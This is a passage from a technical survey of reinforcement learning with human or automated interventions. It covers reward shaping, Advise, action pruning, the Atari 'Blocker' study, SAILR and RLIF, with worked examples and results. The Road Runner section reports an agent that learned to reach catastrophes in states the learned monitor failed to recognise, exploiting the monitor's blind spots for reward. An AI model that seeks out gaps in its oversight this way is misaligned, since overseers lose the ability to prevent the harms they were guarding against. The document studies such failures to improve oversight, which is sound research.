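The reward needed to cancel a penalty grows with the delay. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a penalty of 10 takes a reward of about 1,940 if the episode ends 50 steps later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalises the method so that the program can cancel each added reward or penalty after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. It must cancel each one exactly once and never in advance. A longer delay can be useful because the extra reward guides the agent for longer before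 the agent learns that this reward adds nothing overall.

They tested the idea in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The extra reward was larger for squares the agent had rarely visited. The results below are from the setting where this extra reward distorted behaviour most.

| Exploration bonus | Steps to converge | Episode length afterwards |
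|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The last three rows use a version that first subtracts the running average of the bonus. Without that adjustment, repayment at the end failed completely, because a bonus at every step had made the last step of each episode seem very bad to the agent, which then had to unlearn this. With an intervention penalty, the final repayment would be positive instead, and an agent might at first learn to end episodes quickly.

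### Adjusting the penalty for each action

All potential-based methods require the total future extra reward to be the same for every action in a state. This is stricter than necessary, because the optimal policy does not change as long as the best action in each state stays best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ADOPS, a method that lets this total differ between actions within that limit.

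The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward (Q_task and V_task) and for the extra reward (V_extra). For an extra reward F on a move from s to s′, the program computes

D = V_task(s) − Q_task(s,a) + V_extra(s) − γV_extra(s′) − F.

If the action is worse than the current policy under the task reward, the program adds min(0, D − ε) to F, where ε is a tiny positive number, so the action stays worse overall. If the action is at least as good, the program adds max(0, D), so that the action does not become worse overall.

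On the two-route map with a penalty of 10 for entering N, if the agent currently takes the long route, going to N is better by the task reward, and D = 7.29 − 9 + 0 − 0 + 10 = 8.29. The program reduces the penalty to 1.71, exactly the short route's advantage under the task reward, so both routes return 7.29. If the agent currently takes the short route, N keeps its full penalty, but the program subtracts slightly more than 8.29 for going to L₁. The short route then returns −1 and the long route slightly less.

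An agent on the long route therefore has no reason either to switch or to stay, but once it switches, it has a reason not to go back. Forbes and colleagues' proof assumes that training never settles on the long route in this situation. They argue that any algorithm with enough local exploration would meet this assumption. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the route it already takes would violate it. The proof also requires accurate value estimates, which an agent lacks early in training, when human help matters most.

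They compared the methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that an agent needs an exploration bonus to find them. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the penalty needed to cancel a bonus at the end could be about 10¹⁹ times the bonus. The agent whose bonuses were cancelled at the end of the episode never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus one step later did significantly worse than the plain bonus (p = 0.009 with the running average subtracted and 0.031 without). PIES did well at first, then deteriorated as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

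ADOPS clearly beat PIES (p < 0.001). All three versions of ADOPS also scored higher on average than the plain bonus, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference for only one (p = 0.038). In that version, the correction starts at zero and grows during training, so it gives no protection at the start, when the value estimates are poor.

### Treating an objection as evidence

All these methods turn the objection into a number on the same scale as the reward, and the designer has to choose that number. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoid the choice. Their algorithm, Advise, treats "right" and "wrong" labels as evidence about whether an action is optimal. It has one parameter, C, the probability that a label is correct. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal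 is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. With C = 0.8, a "wrong" label is four times as likely for a bad action as for an optimal one. One such label (Δ = −1) gives a probability of 0.2 that the action is optimal, two give 0.06 and three give 0.015. A "right" label cancels a "wrong" one. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the formula always gives 0.5.

If a state has exactly one optimal action, labels for the other actions count too. The program weights each action by C^Δ, using that action's own Δ, times (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δ values, and normalises the weights to sum to 1. It then multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own estimates of how likely each action is to be best, and normalises again.

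Suppose the overseer objects once to entering N. The labels give 0.2 for N and 0.8 for L₁. An agent whose own experience gives N a probability of 0.9 multiplies the two sources, getting 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for N and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for L₁, so it still goes to N about 69% of the time. An agent with no experience goes there 20% of the time. The objection therefore has less influence as the agent gains experience, without anyone having to set a schedule for phasing it out.

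Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of a human. They compared Advise with adding the labels to the reward. The table gives the gain in total reward over an agent without labels, as a fraction of the maximum possible.

| Labels | Pac-Man, added to reward | Pac-Man, Advise | Frogger, added to reward | Frogger, Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
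| Every action, always correct | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 10% of actions, always correct | −0.47 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Every action, 55% correct | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Half of actions, 80% correct | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Advise did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The comparisons somewhat favour Advise, because the team gave it the true value of C each time but tuned the reward for each label only on the case where all labels were correct. When the true value was 0.8 and Advise assumed 0.55, the labels had almost no effect. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a suboptimal policy.

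Advise does not change the task reward or its optimal policy, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the labels. Griffith and colleagues assume that the human knows the optimal action and that random errors corrupt some labels before they reach the agent. Interventions create a further difficulty, because an overseer who says nothing when the agent does well supplies only "wrong" labels. If the overseer objects to 10% of the agent's moves into N, then after 100 visits Δ is about −10, and the formula gives a probability of about one in a million that the move is optimal. To correct for this, the designer would have to count silence as weak evidence for the action, which Advise does not do.

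### Blocking actions that cannot be optimal

In the lava example, the overseer kept the agent on its square whenever it tried to step into a pit. Abel and colleagues also worked out when such blocking, or *action pruning*, is safe. Suppose the overseer has an estimate Q_H of the optimal Q-values that is never wrong by more than β. The program blocks an action if

Q_H(s,a) < max_{a′} Q_H(s,a′) − 2β.

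This never removes an optimal action. In the worst case, the overseer rates the optimal action β too low and another action β too high, so the optimal action can appear at most 2β worse. By the same reasoning, every remaining action is at most 4β worse than the optimal one.

Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one such action followed by optimal behaviour. An agent that makes a mistake of this size at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is ten times the stated limit when γ = 0.9.

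On the two-route map with β = 0.5, the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 1 below the highest estimate. If the estimates are exact, it blocks L₁, which is 1.71 below. If a nervous supervisor rates N at −1, that estimate is wrong by 10, and the program blocks the optimal action. Setting β to 10 to match the supervisor's actual error would prevent this, but the program would then block nothing on this map. Pruning helps most when the bad actions are disastrous, as with lava, because the program can identify them from even a rough estimate.

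If the optimal action always remains available, the penalty for attempting a blocked action can be arbitrarily large without changing the optimal policy, but it can also be too small. For example, if every move carries a penalty of 4 and a blocked attempt carries none, the agent does best by staying in place and repeatedly attempting the blocked action.

Abel and colleagues tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified Pong to which they added a speed limit with a large penalty. A program blocked one agent from exceeding the limit but not the other. After 400,000 actions the two performed about equally well, but over all of training the unblocked agent's total return was about five times worse. In a taxi game, the program blocked attempts to drop a passenger anywhere but the destination, and two quite different learning algorithms earned more reward as a result.

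### Evidence from interventions and the limit of every guarantee

Of these experiments, only those on pruning included interventions that stopped the agent, and a program made them according to a fixed rule. Advise used simulated labels, the conversion of advice and PIES used rules that favoured certain moves, and the repayment methods and ADOPS used exploration bonuses. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, a demonstration by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, people advised an agent live, but they gave advice through a potential and did not take control. It is therefore an open question how well these methods would work when a person takes over a robot.

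Even a method that worked perfectly would have the same limit, because an optimal policy that stays the same whatever the overseer signals depends only on the task reward and the transitions. If N is the hospital corridor, where the designer left the harm of each passage out of the task reward, such a method still leads the robot back there, however often the staff object. Advise and pruning can keep the robot away, but only by letting the human overrule the task reward, and their guarantees apply only if that never happens.

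## Penalties for dangers the task reward leaves out

In the hospital corridor, the intervention penalty should change the optimal policy, because the task reward omits a harm h that occurs each time the robot passes through. Only the staff who object to the robot know about this harm.

### The task's optimum and the human's

The *task's optimum* is the policy with the highest return J(π) under the reward the designer wrote. The *human's optimum* is the policy with the highest J(π) − H(π), where H(π) is the expected discounted harm that the human can see but the reward omits. With h = 5, the short route through N is worth 9 − 5 = 4 once harm is subtracted, and the long route around N is worth 7.29. The task's optimum therefore takes the short route, while the human's optimum takes the long one.

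An agent with an intervention penalty maximises J(π) − c·N(π), where J(π) is the expected task return, N(π) is the discounted number of interventions and c is the penalty for each one. Maximising this gives the human's optimal policy if interventions follow the harm closely enough and c is large enough. In the slides *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans (2017) describes a human who blocks bad actions and gives a large negative reward for them. He says the human "interactively defines a new MDP". The designer hopes that the new MDP's optimal policies are the ones the human wants.

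### Blocking and penalising in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues, a team that included Evans, tested this idea in 2017. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action a in state s.
2. If the human considers a catastrophic, the human sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
3. The program records s, a and whether the human blocked the action.
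4. The team trains a neural network, the *Blocker*, to predict the human's decisions. Once it does well on examples held back from training, it replaces the human permanently and goes on blocking and penalising.

The penalty applies to the action the agent proposed, because the agent has no record of the action that replaced it. In Wu and colleagues' driving system, by contrast, the penalised record contains the human's correction.

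Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophe as an outcome the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. They chose only outcomes a person can prevent at the last moment, so the overseer needs no skill at the game. Two members of the team watched every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. The Blocker then supervised the agent at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Catastrophe | What the Blocker did | Catastrophes with blocking |
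|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | paddle near the bottom of the screen | moved the paddle up | none |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | made the same move without firing | none |
| Road Runner | dying on the first level | made the agent choose again | 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner it died at a rate of 0.005 per frame, 50 times the rate with blocking. Blocking did not seem to slow learning, and the blocked agents scored much better than agents that only received the penalty.

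The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with designs it had not been trained on, including an agent that the team had previously rewarded for moving its paddle into the forbidden zone.

### Why a penalty alone did not work

The penalty-only agents kept causing catastrophes throughout training. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best return any agent achieved by 46 points, so no later reward could make up for a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the margin was 15,000. The penalised version of Pong therefore had the right optimal policy, but the agent did not keep to it.

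Saunders and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no penalties for entering it. Each update still changes the network's outputs for many situations, and nothing corrects a gradual drift back towards the forbidden action. Eventually the agent tries the action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

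To test this explanation, the team counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe late in training. They switched off learning, random actions, or both.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | on | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | on | 0.079 |
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | off | 0.003 |
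| Always the most probable action | off | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, which suggests that exploration was not the main cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts with or without the randomness. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

The agent can still forget to avoid a dangerous action, but blocking makes this forgetting harmless. When the agent attempts the action again, the Blocker stops it and applies the penalty, which teaches the agent to avoid the action again. The Blocker does not forget, because its training has ended.

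In Space Invaders the penalty was also too small. The learning algorithm there reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could not exceed the reward for one ordinary success. If shooting through a barrier led to several hits, it could still be the better choice under the penalised reward. The plots in the 2018 conference version by Saunders and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference, with a vertical scale for total catastrophes that reaches 80 in Pong and 180,000 in Space Invaders.

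In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that a self-driving car that learns from penalties alone would have to hit people many times before it learned to avoid them, and would later forget and hit more. He expects an agent trained with blocking to eventually stop proposing the blocked actions, and then to be safe to deploy. The Pong figures support this for an agent that has stopped learning and always takes its most probable action, but an agent that keeps learning still needs the Blocker.

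### The agent that found the Blocker's mistakes

Road Runner was harder because the task reward can favour dying, rather than just failing to penalise it, when the agent has limited skill. The player runs from a coyote and collects points. A good player gains nothing by losing a life, but an agent that plays the second level badly can score more by dying at exactly the right moment on the first, because the game then sends it back to repeat part of that level.

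The first Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent now ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker probably failed to recognise this position because it looked different from the training examples.

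When the Blocker misses a catastrophe, the agent is neither stopped nor penalised, and in this game it also gains points. The best available policy therefore includes causing the catastrophes that the Blocker misses. Random exploration is enough to find one, and the reward then reinforces the behaviour. A misjudgement that would be rare if the agent's behaviour stayed the same can become common after training.

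The team checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This improvement suggests that mistakes in the human's labels had caused many of the earlier deaths, although the retrained Blocker still failed to prevent some.

Saunders and colleagues deliberately accepted the opposite mistake, blocking harmless actions. The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. A designer can notice when the threshold is so low that the agent learns nothing, but it is harder to notice when the agent has learned a decent policy and the Blocker is ruling out a better one.

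### The hours of human work

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time as

C = t × ρ × N_cat,

where t is the time to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

As the agent learns, further examples become harder to collect. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The team estimates that collecting examples in Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from.

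The penalty caused a similar problem in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left, and after a few penalties for shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier. The human would have needed about 70 hours to collect examples at the other two barriers. The team solved this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right.

Even so, handing over to the Blocker saved a lot of time. Labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and the team estimates that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125. (The labelling rate implies 500 hours, unless the 40,000 counts only the frames on which the agent chose an action, which was one in four.)

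More recent systems also automate the correction. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), Deng and colleagues describe an intervention agent for robots that decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control. It learns alongside the policy it supervises, and a human can still take over as a backstop. Because the agent keeps learning, it can adapt when the policy starts to behave in new ways, which a fixed Blocker cannot do, but it could in principle also forget what it learned earlier.

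### SAILR and its surrogate task

Unlike the Atari study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, by Wagener, Boots and Cheng, includes a theorem about how good and how safe the final policy will be. The overseer is automated. They assume that the designer can list the unsafe states, and that an agent which enters one never gets out and earns no reward there. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent should earn a high return while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe state below a limit δ.

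Their algorithm, SAILR, has a *backup policy* μ, such as braking until the robot stops. It also has an estimate Q̄(s,a) of the discounted probability of ending up unsafe if the agent takes action a in state s and μ takes over afterwards. SAILR intervenes if

Q̄(s,a) − Q̄(s,μ) > η,

where Q̄(s,μ) is the estimated risk if μ acts straight away, and η is a threshold. Suppose η = 0.05. If the agent's action has a risk of 0.10 and the backup's is 0.02, the difference is 0.08 and SAILR intervenes. If both risks are 0.9, it doesn't intervene, because the backup policy could not improve matters. A rule that looked only at the risk of the agent's action would block the agent there for no benefit.

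After an intervention, μ steers the real robot to safety, but the learning algorithm never receives that part of the run. It learns from a *surrogate task*, a modified version of the problem in which the agent's rejected action ends the episode in an artificial final state. The agent receives a negative reward R̃ for that action and no reward afterwards.

Peng and colleagues had no next state to record for an overridden action. SAILR also uses the artificial state for this purpose, so it can record the agent's own action with the penalty. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the surrogate task without special treatment of safety.

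### What SAILR guarantees

Suppose the algorithm finds a policy π̂ whose return in the surrogate task is within ε of the best, and R̃ = −1. The theorem compares π̂ with any other policy π*, with both running in the original task without interventions:

V^{π*}(d₀) − V^{π̂}(d₀) ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] · P_G(π*) + ε

V̄^{π̂}(d₀) ≤ Q̄(d₀,μ) + min{σ + η, 2γ}/(1 − γ) + ε

Here d₀ is the distribution of start states, V is the expected return, and V̄ is the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state. The term P_G(π*) is the probability that π* would trigger the intervention rule G, averaged over time horizons:

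P_G(π*) = (1 − γ) Σ_h γ^h · Prob(π* triggers an intervention in its first h steps).

The performance bound depends on how often the comparison policy, π*, would itself trigger interventions. If π* would never trigger one, π̂ is at most ε worse than π*. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and P_G(π*) = 0.01 allows a further loss of 2. At P_G(π*) = 0.5, the further loss allowed is 100, so the bound no longer rules out any return. The proof gives a tighter factor, (2 − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 101 instead of 200 for this γ, but the paper rounds it up.

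In the safety bound, Q̄(d₀,μ) is the backup policy's estimated risk from the start. The number σ limits how far Q̄ may fall short in a single step. For every safe state and every action,

Q̄(s,a) + σ ≥ c(s,a) + γ E[Q̄(s′,μ)],

where c(s,a) is 1 on entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. If Q̄ is exact or suitably pessimistic, σ is 0. With η = 0 as well, π̂ is at most ε more dangerous than the estimate for the backup policy. The paper calls a rule that satisfies this condition, with Q̄ between 0 and γ, *σ-admissible*.

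For a general penalty of size p, the first bound becomes (p + 1/(1 − γ))·P_G(π*) + ε, and the last term of the safety bound becomes ε/p. A larger penalty therefore gives a stronger safety guarantee for an imperfectly trained policy, but a weaker performance guarantee if π* would trigger interventions. The penalty's size does not affect which policies are optimal as long as the agent has a permitted action in every state where SAILR might intervene. The paper calls such a set of interventions *partial*, and the rule above always produces one if η is at least 0.

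In the paper's counterexample, an agent can earn 1 by moving to a state whose only action triggers an intervention, or earn 0 by going elsewhere. With a penalty p for the intervention, the first choice returns 1 − γp. If γ = 0.9, the agent makes this choice whenever p is below 1.11, and after training, with nobody to intervene, it ends up in the unsafe state. A longer delay before the intervention requires a larger p, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every such task.

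### SAILR's experiments

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. In the first task, a point-shaped robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but it must stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The policy that earns the most reward therefore leaves the safe area on every lap. In the second task, the half-cheetah earns reward for forward speed, but one part of its body must stay between heights of 0.4 and 1. The penalty was 2 for the point robot and 0.1 for the half-cheetah. They repeated each run with 10 random seeds for the point robot and 8 for the half-cheetah.

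The SAILR paper compares its method with others that treat safety as an explicit constraint during optimisation. For the point robot, all three versions of SAILR had higher returns, longer safe episodes after training and fewer violations during training. For the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations, and its return after training was comparable to that of CPO, one of the constraint-based methods. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of values.

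The theorem does not fully explain this success. One version for the point robot used η = 0.08, and the version that planned ahead for the half-cheetah used η = 0.2, both with γ = 0.99. Even with σ = 0, the threshold terms in the safety bound are then 8 and 20. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in these cases and the evidence for safety comes from the experiments. Two other versions for the point robot used η = 0, so their bound depends on the quality of the risk estimate.

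The results depended heavily on that estimate. In the main experiments, the estimated risk rose gradually as the robot approached the boundary. When the team counted only actual boundary crossings, only the version with an accurate model of the point robot was both safe during training and successful afterwards. With a model that halved the robot's mass, violations accumulated and the return fell.

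The half-cheetah experiment also included a simple rule that looked one step ahead and ended the episode if the predicted height was outside 0.4 to 0.9. The rule prevented every violation during training, but the trained robot was consistently unsafe without it. This is probably because by the time the rule was triggered, every available action would have triggered it, so the interventions were not partial. As in the counterexample, the robot could gain speed until the rule ended the episode. Training with this rule produced a safe robot only when the penalty was relatively large, whereas any penalty above zero was enough with the version of SAILR that planned 16 steps ahead.

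### When the constraint is false

In the map example, a penalty of 10 for entering N sends the robot round the corridor. If the corridor does harm of h = 5, this detour raises the robot's true return from 4 to 7.29. If the overseer is merely nervous and h = 0, it lowers the true return from 9 to 7.29. The robot receives the same objections in the same place in both cases, so it cannot tell from its training data whether the penalty is teaching it a constraint missing from the task reward or a false one.

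Missing a danger can lose far more return than an unnecessary detour, which loses at most the short route's lead of 1.71. If the designer thinks the objection is justified with probability q, the short route has an expected true return of 9 − qh, so avoiding N is better when qh exceeds 1.71. With h = 5, q must be above 34%, but with h = 200, 1% is enough. This supports the low threshold that Saunders and colleagues chose for disasters, but not a low threshold for minor faults.

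In Space Invaders, forbidding the agent to shoot the barriers may be a false constraint, because it rules out a strategy that might earn points: shooting a narrow slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it. Saunders and colleagues found that their agent did not appear to use this strategy anyway, and that blocking did not lower its score. A stronger agent might have lost points, but the experiment could not have shown this.

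SAILR's performance bound doesn't distinguish between an overseer that blocks dangerous behaviour and one that blocks good behaviour. If π* is the task's optimum and runs through real dangers, a large P_G(π*) means that the overseer is working as intended, and the "loss" is return that the agent should give up. If π* is the best safe policy, a large P_G(π*) means that the overseer is blocking good behaviour. With an exact risk estimate, the safest possible backup policy and η = 0, a perfectly safe π* never triggers an intervention, so the term is zero. But that requires a correct list of unsafe states, and a human overseer's objections are valuable because nobody has written such a list.

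The designer therefore needs information that the interventions do not contain. Saunders and colleagues suggest asking the human to explain what made an action catastrophic, to train a more robust Blocker from fewer examples. Such explanations would also help the designer here. A human might intervene because "the robot blocks the trolleys" or because "the corridor looks narrow". The penalty is the same either way, but a designer who reads the explanation can check whether trolleys use the corridor.

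## Avoiding interventions as the only goal

In the hospital example, the designer had to weigh an incomplete task reward against objections that might be mistaken. RLIF has no task reward, only the −1 on the agent's last transition before each intervention. This is convenient for a task such as unfolding cloth, where a program that scores success is hard to write but a person can easily see that the robot is doing it wrong.

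The drawback of RLIF is that any policy that never provokes an intervention earns the highest possible return, 0. Doing nothing is therefore optimal unless the human intervenes in response. In *Res-HIL*, a robot that does nothing may also avoid the penalty, but it misses the reward for success.

### What RLIF assumes about the expert

Luo and colleagues do not assume that the expert acts well, only that the expert is more likely to intervene when the agent acts badly. Their model separates acting from judging. The expert chooses corrections with a policy π_exp, but judges actions by Q_ref, the Q-function of a possibly better policy π_ref, called the *reference policy*. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the probability of an intervention is

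β if Q_ref(s, a_exp) > Q_ref(s, a) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here a_exp is the action the expert would take, δ is the shortfall the expert tolerates, and β is close to 1, for example 0.95.

From assumptions of this kind they derive a limit on how much task return the learned policy loses:

V* − V_RLIF ≤ min{V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp} + δε/(1 − γ).

The V terms are the expected task returns, from the start states, of the optimal policy, the learned policy, the reference policy and the expert. The first term on the right is the loss of the reference policy or the expert, whichever is better. The second covers the shortfalls that the expert allows without intervening. ε is the share of visited states in which the learned policy disagrees with the expert or the share in which it disagrees with the reference policy, whichever is larger. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,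 on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

Luo and colleagues compare RLIF with DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner learns to imitate those actions. DAgger's bound has the same second term as RLIF's, but its first term is always the expert's own loss, V* − V_exp. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions, although a smaller upper bound on the loss does not prove that the loss itself is smaller.

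Under the rule above, the loss can also exceed the proven bound. Suppose an overseer on the two-route map knows that the short route is better but would personally take the long one, and let δ = 1. The rule compares the agent's action with the overseer's own choice, L₁. Neither route is worse than L₁, so the overseer has no reason to object to either, and RLIF may settle on the long route. This loses 1.71, which is more than the bound of 1.

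The proof uses a stricter rule, in which the human also intervenes if the agent's action falls more than δ below the *reference policy's* action. Under this rule the human would object to L₁, and the agent would learn the short route. But Luo and colleagues also assume that the expert's own policy would never trigger an intervention, and in this example it would. The assumption holds only if δ is at least 1.71, and a δ that large lets the agent take the long route too. In general, the assumption means that the reference policy can beat the expert by at most δ/(1 − γ). Unless δ is large, we cannot use the theorem to explain how an agent could learn to do far better than a weak expert.

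### Results with weak experts

RLIF did far better in simulation. The tasks were to rotate a pen in a robot hand and to make two robots, the walker and the hopper, move forward. Luo and colleagues trained programs of varying skill to act as the expert. They compared RLIF with DAgger and with HG-DAgger, a variant in which the expert takes over and the learner imitates the expert's actions. Scores for the pen are success rates in per cent. For the other two tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

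| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 73.5 | 78.1 | 54.1 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.5 | 8.9 | 54.1 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109.0 | 53.6 | 57.9 | 44.5 |
| Walker | about 20 | 102.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109.2 | 80.3 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 25.2 | 19.5 | 64.8 |

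With the weakest experts, both forms of DAgger scored below plain imitation, which used no interventions at all. Copying bad corrections made the learner worse. RLIF hardly suffered on the walker and the hopper, because it doesn't copy the corrections, although it does store them. (They enter the replay buffer with a reward of 0, since nobody interrupts the expert. A bad correction therefore looks faultless until the agent tries the same action and provokes an intervention.)

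The comparison favours RLIF in one respect. Its simulated expert used the Q-function of a strong policy to decide when to intervene, even when the expert's own actions were poor. DAgger did not get this information, because in its runs the expert intervened when its action differed enough from the agent's.

An ablation on the walker suggests how much this judgement helped. With an expert at the 20 level, RLIF scored 102.9 when Q_ref came from data at the 110 level, 66.8 at the 60 level and 33.6 at the 10 level. The last score is above HG-DAgger's 11.9 but below plain imitation. An overseer who acts badly but judges well is realistic for driving, where passengers can tell that a driver is reckless, but less realistic for grasping when a novice cannot tell a good grasp from a bad one.

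RLIF's buffer also started with 10 to 50 recorded runs from expert-level datasets, with all their rewards set to 0. These runs probably helped, since on the hopper even interventions at random moments led to high scores.

### A real robot, and other people

Luo and colleagues then replaced the simulated expert with a person and the simulated robot with a seven-joint arm. In the first task, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using only camera images. In the second, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse and gave it back by letting go. Training started from five imperfect demonstrations.

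The robot inserted the peg in all 20 trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes including resets. It unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. A robot with a true success rate of 86% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 trials.

RLIF did worse in the experiments of Teegavarapu and colleagues, where four people supervised two simulated tasks, lifting an object and moving a can. It failed to learn either task within its budgets of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. The budget alone does not explain the difference, because the real arm received ten commands a second for 20 minutes, which is at most 12,000 steps. But an episode lasted at most 50 steps on the real arm and about 400 in the longer simulated task. The critic has much more to learn when a −1 comes at the end of a long stretch of mediocre behaviour.

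The timing of the interventions may matter as well. Teegavarapu and colleagues used held-out data from their earlier study to test how well different rules predicted when people had stepped in. A rule of the kind RLIF assumes, based on how bad the current action is, caught 45% of the interventions, but only 11% of its alarms were correct. Random alarms at the same overall rate as the human interventions were correct 8% of the time. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the interventions, and 17.5% of its alarms were correct. Neither rule predicts interventions well, and the kind assumed in RLIF's theory does only slightly better than chance.

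### The policies that nobody interrupts

Even an overseer who follows a fixed rule perfectly may not give the agent enough information to solve the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, argue that avoiding interventions is often necessary for solving a task but not sufficient. An overseer may step in to prevent a crash yet tolerate a lot of safe but useless behaviour.

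A geometric picture makes this precise. Describe each policy by its *visit frequencies*, the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t · Prob(s_t = s and a_t = a).

Not every list of frequencies is achievable, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives or starts there. These balance conditions are linear equations, so the achievable frequencies form a *polytope*, a flat-sided solid such as a cube, usually in many dimensions.

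Let φ(s,a) be the probability that the human intervenes in state s after action a. The expected number of discounted interventions is then

N(π) = Σ φ(s,a) μ(s,a) / (1 − γ),

with the sum over all pairs. This is linear in μ, and a linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value on a *face*: a corner, an edge, a flat side or, if the function is constant, the whole solid. RLIF's optimal policies are exactly the ones whose visit frequencies lie on that face. If some policy triggers no interventions at all, the face contains every achievable μ that is zero wherever φ is positive.

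We can see how the face depends on the overseer by also allowing the agent on the two-route map to wait at S for any length of time without penalty.

| Overseer objects to | Policies that avoid interventions | Task returns |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ and waiting | the short route | 9 |
| L₁ | the short route, with any amount of waiting first | 0 to 9 |
| N | the long route, with any amount of waiting first | 0 to 7.29 |
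| nothing | all | 0 to 9 |

In the first row, the human intervenes on every deviation from the optimal policy, so the face is a single point and RLIF finds the short route without learning about the reward of 10 at the goal. This point determines the agent's actions only in the states the agent reaches. In the second row, RLIF scores an agent that waits forever as highly as one that goes straight to G.

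*Informativeness* is how well avoiding interventions alone ensures good task performance. One measure is the gap between the highest and lowest task return on the face. The gap is 0 in the first row and 9 in the second, which is as large as it would be if the overseer had never objected.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with a very informative overseer on a six-by-six grid. Under the hidden reward, following one route was much better than leaving it, and the simulated expert intervened when the agent's action was clearly worse than what the expert would have done. RLIF's estimated values differed from the true ones, but its policy matched the optimal policy all along the route.

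When the face contains more than one point, the agent has to end up somewhere on it. A designer might hope for a sensible general rule, such as choosing the most random policy that avoids interventions, or the one that moves least. But no fixed rule of this kind suits every task reward. The reason takes only a line of algebra. Suppose the rule picks the frequencies μ₁, and the face also contains μ₂. Let the task reward for each pair be R(s,a) = μ₂(s,a) − μ₁(s,a). The second policy's return then exceeds the first's by

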